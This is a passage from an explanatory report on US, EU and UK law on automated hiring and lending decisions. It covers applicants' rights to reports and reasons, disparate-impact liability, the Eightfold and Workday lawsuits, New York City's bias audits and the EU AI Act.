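The second step matters most when the report is wrong. If a social media check has attributed someone else's posts to the applicant, the applicant can say so while the job is still open. Lenders don't have to send a copy of the report before refusing a loan, so a borrower usually discovers an error after the refusal.

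Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* notes that these duties can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model makes the decision. However, they depend on the use of a consumer report, so an employer that uses its own software to score only the CV it received doesn't owe them to the applicant.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, arguing that its applicant profiles are consumer reports. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, they allege that Eightfold secretly scored people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and that employers often discarded lower-ranked candidates without reading their applications. According to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, they also allege that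 the profiles drew on social media, location data, device tracking and cookies. The applicants say they had no chance to see or correct any of it.

Eightfold denies the allegations. In April, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' submissions for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also says it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports.

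The case may depend on where the data came from. If Eightfold only compares a CV with a job description on the employer's behalf, it resembles software the employer could have run itself. If it adds information gathered elsewhere and supplies the result to many employers, it looks much more like a credit bureau. Pymetrics would fall in between. It reused people's game results for other employers, but it had collected those results itself, and the Act exempts reports that contain only information about the reporting company's own dealings with a person.

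The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the applicants' argument in a 2024 circular on hiring data. It rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw, so the court will have to interpret the Act without it.

The case began in a California state court and has since moved to federal court. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it as No. 3:26-cv-1768. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) describes the latest reported step, a brief from 9 July 2026 in which Eightfold again asked for dismissal. A ruling on that request would decide only whether the case can continue. A complete victory for the applicants would let people see the profile and challenge mistakes in it, but it wouldn't give them a right to know why an employer rejected them.

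### Reasons for refusing a loan

US loan applicants have a right to the reasons for an adverse decision, whatever data the lender used. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach its minimum score. If the lender used a credit bureau score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

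The consumer bureau explained what this means for complex models in two circulars. The first, from 2022, says that a lender can't use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It adds that the usual methods for explaining a complex model only approximate it, so the lender has to check that the approximation is accurate. The second, from 2023, says that a lender can't pick the nearest reason from the government's sample form if the real reason isn't on it. A lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shop would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

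Both circulars appear to have survived the bureau's withdrawals of May 2025. They only interpret the law, so Regulation B would still require specific reasons without them.

A US lender using the German retailer's data might therefore have to tell an applicant that the main reasons were a Yahoo address and an order placed after midnight. The notice would be accurate, but applicants would mostly learn from it to change their email provider. Under Regulation B, the lender has to name the factor but doesn't have to say how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

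### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to human intervention and can contest the decision.

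The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit bureau cannot avoid the rule by arguing that it only calculates a score and the lender decides (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the bureau gave a general outline but kept the weights secret.

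The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau would have no duty to give one and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked.

The court didn't say exactly how strong the influence must be. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly qualifies. A lender that studies the income of 100 applicants below that score, then refuses 60 and approves 40, probably doesn't. The reasoning isn't specific to credit, so it could also apply to a hiring vendor if employers almost always follow its "do not recommend" ratings.

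### What an explanation must contain

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month (C-203/22). The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

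The court suggested that a company might adequately explain an automated decision by showing how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. If the company regards some of the information as a trade secret, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

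### Two letters about the same refusal

Suppose a lender's model awards points for four factors and the cut-off is 110. One applicant gets 100. To find the main reasons for rejecting her, the lender compares her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts this method, among others.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
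|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Late payments | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Income relative to debts | 34 | 24 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | 112 | 12 |

A rejection letter is useless to the applicant if it says only, "After careful consideration, our automated system found that your application does not meet our lending criteria," because she can't tell whether the lender made a mistake or what she might change. In the US, this letter would also be unlawful unless it told her how to get the specific reasons. Adding the model's full formula wouldn't help her.

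A useful letter would read: "You scored 100 points and needed 110. The main reason is that you are using 92% of your card limits. At 50%, you would have scored 113, and we would have approved the loan. Your short credit history also lowered the score. The card balances come from the attached credit bureau report. If they are wrong, tell us or the bureau, and we will look at your application again."

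In the US, the lender could meet Regulation B's standard for reasons by giving only "card balances relative to limits" and "length of credit history". The sentence about 50% is closer to what the EU court suggested and is probably the most useful to the applicant.

With a more complex model, which has no table of points, the lender can find the effect of a change, such as a lower balance, by running the application again with that change. The change still has to be one the applicant could realistically make. Telling her that she would have passed if she were ten years older doesn't help her, even if it's accurate. The lender also shouldn't promise that she will be approved next time, since other parts of her file may have changed by then.

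### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since early 2026, companies have generally been able to use software alone to make significant decisions, even when none of the three exceptions applies. They still have to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The older restrictions mostly remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

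The difference is smaller than it sounds for refused applicants, because they still have the right to have a person look at their case. The two EU rulings came after Brexit, so UK courts can take them into account but don't have to follow them.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado's new law covers both loans and jobs, and it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

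The new law replaced SB 24-205 of 2024, and some descriptions confuse the two. SB 24-205 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems and to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, the US Justice Department joined the case and a judge suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The new law drops those duties and focuses on what companies tell applicants and what applicants can ask for.

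The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A lender or employer with a covered system has four main duties towards applicants:

1. Before using the system, give clear notice. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
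2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played. Explain the applicant's rights and how to find out the system's name, its developer and the types and sources of data it used.
3. On request, explain how to obtain and correct the personal data.
4. On request, provide human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

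The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have the record corrected if the software recorded eight years of experience as three, but can't demand a higher score for teamwork.

The fourth duty could be much weaker than it looks because the statute doesn't define "commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence and can't simply default to the system's output. At pymetrics' average rate, a typical position would produce about 1,000 "do not recommend" results. If a fifth of those applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews for one position would take 50 hours. Some employers will surely argue that this isn't commercially reasonable.

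The statute also doesn't explicitly require the company to give reasons. That requirement comes from the draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August. Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" isn't a specific enough reason, but "credit score and length of employment" is. An applicant given the second explanation still wouldn't know which factor mattered more or how far short they fell.

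The draft is stricter about inferences. If an employer rejected someone because software had inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and location, the letter would have to state the inference and the data behind it. An employer using a personality tool might have to tell a candidate that it rejected them for low "steadiness", inferred from their LinkedIn profile. Some employers would probably stop using the tool to avoid sending such a letter.

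The department revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, so the details may change. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revision still went beyond the statute and that companies needed at least twelve more months. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

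A lender doesn't have to send a second notice if its federal adverse action notice also contains the information Colorado requires.

### California's narrower rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect for existing systems on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which excludes many smaller ones. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

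| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that replace, or substantially replace, human decisions |
| Before the decision | Notice | Notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
| After a refusal | A description within 30 days, without a request | An explanation of the system's logic and the outcome, on request |
| Human review | On request, if commercially reasonable | One way for a business to avoid offering an opt-out |

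Suppose software scores 40 job applicants, and a recruiter reads every CV alongside its score before choosing five to interview. If the recruiter understands the scores, considers the other evidence and has authority to disagree, California's rules don't apply. Colorado's law probably does, because the scores helped determine who was chosen. Seyfarth reports that Colorado's draft rules would presume that a score influenced the decision whenever the decision-maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it, unless the employer could show otherwise.

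California's right to opt out also has exceptions that limit its usefulness to job applicants. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A business can also avoid offering one by letting people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision.

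For loans, the difference between California and Colorado is larger. California's rules list lending among the decisions they cover, but its privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and credit bureaus handle under federal law. A Californian whose bank refuses a loan will therefore usually have to rely on the federal adverse action notice. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's law covers various kinds of data that California exempts.

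## Discrimination liability, required audits and enforcement

An applicant who learns why she was refused still can't tell whether the system harms her group more than others. Intentional discrimination is hard to prove when a model never receives race or sex as an input, so the main US legal theory for challenging such systems has been disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. The federal government has been abandoning that theory since 2025, leaving enforcement mostly to private lawsuits, states and cities.

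### How a disparate impact case works

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. In 1991 Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A case under Title VII has three stages:

1. The applicants show that a specific practice, such as a filter, selects their group at a significantly lower rate.
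2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

Applicants who showed an impact ratio of 0.71 in a large sample would probably get past the first stage. The employer would then need evidence that the filter predicts good work. Few of the vendors in the studies above have published such evidence.

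### Executive Order 14281

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directs all federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and has the administration review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on the theory. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees and injunctions they have already won.

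The White House argues that disparate-impact theory leads to race-oriented policies designed to rebalance outcomes. The argument has some merit, since a lender that searches for a less discriminatory model has to look at its applicants' race. But the law doesn't require equal outcomes. A company whose filter produces a large gap between groups can keep it if the filter serves its purpose and nobody can identify a fairer one that works as well.

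An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but they lose an agency with the power to investigate. That loss matters more for screening software than for a height or diploma requirement, because applicants can read such a requirement in the job advert but have no access to a model's scores.

### The new credit rule

The change goes further for loans. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders serve disadvantaged groups on different terms.

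The Act makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The bureau argues that the Act, unlike some other civil rights laws, has no language about the effects of a practice, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The bureau adds that the Supreme Court has never held that disparate impact applies under every anti-discrimination law.

Opponents can point out that Regulation B had recognised an "effects test" since the 1970s and that congressional reports from the time referred to Griggs. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never before taken the position that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity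 Act Protections in Regulation B* says that the rule practically eliminates special-purpose programmes run by for-profit lenders.

The wording argument is plausible, but courts can reject it. Since 2024, federal courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether they will agree with the bureau's. A borrower could therefore still sue and argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact. Winning damages would be harder, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

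The position now depends on what the applicant applied for:

| Application | Federal statute | Can an applicant claim disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Job (race, sex, religion) | Title VII | Yes, Congress wrote it into the law |
| Job (age) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Courts disagree about applicants |
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Car loan, card or personal loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No, according to the bureau; courts may differ |

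The Supreme Court's ruling on housing limits disparate impact claims by requiring a plaintiff to show that a particular policy caused the statistical gap. But the Fair Housing Act covers lending as well as sales and rentals, so a mortgage lender that stopped testing its model for disparate impact because of the new credit rule would risk liability under the Act.

State law can also fill part of the gap, as the Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest shows, but some states may lose this option. In his order, Trump asks the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules that impose disparate-impact liability, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

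### Can a vendor be liable?

The leading US case on hiring software is a private lawsuit against the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there.

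Workday first argued that it only sells software. Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday hadn't considered hiring Mobley for any of these jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. The EEOC, then under the previous administration, supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024).

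In July 2024 Lin let the new version proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that if employers hand Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants, Workday can be liable as their agent, even if software does the work instead of a person.

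Lin tested the argument with the example of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew, which means nobody would be liable if the vendor couldn't be.

The theory doesn't extend to vendors whose software only carries out an employer's instructions. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company isn't an agent. The same presumably applies to a knock-out question about a driving licence. The theory could still cover the vendor of a model that determines which applicants are suitable. Many products both apply employers' rules and assess suitability, so whether the vendor shares the liability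 may depend on which features the employer switches on.

Mobley lost on three points. Lin dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency because he hadn't alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. She also dismissed his claim that Workday had helped its customers break California law, because he hadn't said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew, but she let him rewrite it. His federal claims of disparate impact went ahead.

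Lin was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Lin made no finding that Workday's tools rejected Mobley or discriminated against anyone.

### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim as a collective action, a group case that includes only people who sign up. It was open to anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines that phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and that the result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection.

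Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, since customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. More than 15,000 people eventually joined.

Workday also argued that its tools' effects might vary between employers because they use the tools differently. Lin held that the applicants could still try to prove an overall effect with statistics, even if some employers showed no gap. The ruling helps the applicants at this stage, but relying on an overall figure could hurt them later. In the pymetrics data, the pooled impact ratio was never below 0.90, although about one position in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants. A similar overall figure for age would favor Workday and could hide gaps at particular employers.

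In March 2026 Lin also rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law lets only employees, not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted this argument (HR Dive, 2026), so Workday may well raise it again on appeal. The age law also gives defendants an easier defence than Title VII does. They can win by showing that the gap resulted from a reasonable factor other than age, and how well an applicant's skills match the advert might qualify.

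### Claims under California law

The applicants later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss them, even though many of the people involved live in other states. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the claims could proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters.

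She also held that, if the allegations are true, Workday is directly liable under that Act for its own part in screening, whether or not the employer is liable. The ruling is significant for vendors because many US software companies have their headquarters in California, and people anywhere in the country could try to use the state's law against them.

The same ruling allowed a disability claim to proceed from a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the tools can treat medical leave and similar gaps in employment as signs of poor health. Lin dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim and a claim that Workday is liable because it uses the tools in its own hiring. Both claims were new, and she had given the applicants permission only to repair their existing complaint.

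Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. This defense is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but not to a claim of disparate impact.

### Who has the data?

Workday also says it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. The applicants asked to see the test data, but a magistrate judge denied their request in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't waive the privilege.

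Maatman and colleagues conclude from the ruling that companies should run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. The ruling may encourage testing, since companies have a reason not to test if they know a bad result will end up in court. But it also lets a vendor advertise its tests while withholding the results from people who say the product harmed them.

The applicants could instead calculate impact ratios themselves if they had records of who applied and what the software recommended. The same judge declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' records because Workday had no right to obtain them on demand, although some customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday. The judge ordered Workday to hand over reports on the demographics of its own workforce, which it hires using the same tools.

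### Workday's attempt to break up the case

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. It also opposed a request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. These would include everyone who fits the definition, even if they don't sign up, and Workday says that would mean millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites both filings and a Reuters report, gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date.

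Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on. The applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data they had obtained didn't include it. The lack of an age analysis is a serious problem for the applicants, though it partly reflects how little data they have been able to get. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age.

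Workday also makes a weaker argument, based on the applicants' statements about 112 employers that used at least one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that didn't. Applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. Most applications fail anyway, so the reports could be this similar even if the AI had a large effect. If older applicants failed 95% of the time without the AI and 97% of the time with it, they would hardly notice the difference, yet their success rate would have fallen by 40%, from 5% to 3%.

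Lin could dissolve the collective without deciding whether the tools discriminate. If she does, few of its members will sue on their own, because one person's claim is rarely worth the cost of hiring a statistician.

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Three states have written rules that deal directly with AI in hiring. None of them makes an employer publish an audit.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Employers also can't use ZIP codes as a proxy for such a group and must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. Illinois applicants can therefore bring a disparate impact claim that doesn't depend on federal policy.

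California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. The regulations also define an employer's agent to include a company that performs hiring tasks on its behalf, much as Lin did in the Workday case. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it did so, and how it responded to the results. An employer that wants credit for its tests will normally have to disclose them rather than keep them privileged.

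Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, which seems overstated. Employers are generally responsible for the selection methods they use, so blaming the software was already a weak defence. The provision should save some argument in court, but applicants still have to prove that discrimination took place.

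### New York City's compulsory audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, takes a different approach. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year. It must then publish a summary on its website, including:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data
- the number of applicants in each group, and how many had no race or sex on record
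- each group's selection rate or scoring rate
- the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two

Employers also have to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit wouldn't address the main claims in the Workday collective.

A tool does not have to pass the audit. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under Title VII could use that ratio as evidence. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If the employer interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, the published ratio may be much better than the ratio for interviews.

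The law's biggest weakness is that it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, without having to tell anyone.

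For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers haven't necessarily broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs aren't covered. The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law.

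In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, and it had received only two complaints in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the right department.

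Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could exceed $500,000 a year for a single tool. But an employer with a bad ratio has good reason to decide that it isn't covered, because the chance of a fine is small and complying would mean publishing the ratio. A better law would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants and require employers to disclose that they use one, even if they believe they are exempt. It would also require separate figures for each job with enough applicants.

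### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires most compliance work to be done before a system goes on sale. It classes software that evaluates or filters job applicants, or scores people's creditworthiness, as high-risk. Fraud detection is exempt. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A vendor will have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The vendor may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to test for bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data isn't enough. This should help lenders in particular, since they often don't know their applicants' race.

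Employers and lenders that use a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that they are using it. Lenders must also assess a credit scoring system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

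The Act sets no minimum impact ratio. Vendors of hiring and credit systems generally check their own compliance, with no outside audit required, and the public won't see selection rates like those that must be published in New York. Systems already on the market when the duties start in December 2027 are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch earlier.

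Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. EU equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact. A rejected applicant can already bring a claim under it, but faces the same difficulty as Mobley in getting the data.

### Audits of recruitment tools in the UK

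The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several companies that supply AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, and published the results in November 2024.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others estimated candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names or other details, often without the candidates' knowledge. Vendors sometimes used these estimates to monitor bias, but the regulator warned that the estimates weren't accurate enough for that. Some companies also collected far more data than they needed from social media and job networking sites, and kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates.

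The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, such as testing for bias properly and collecting less data, and the companies accepted them in full or in part. Most of these problems were inside the vendors' systems, where an applicant or a student investigator on a careers page could not have found them. But the regulator audited only companies that agreed to take part and did not name them in its report, so an employer choosing between vendors can't tell from it which tools had the problems.
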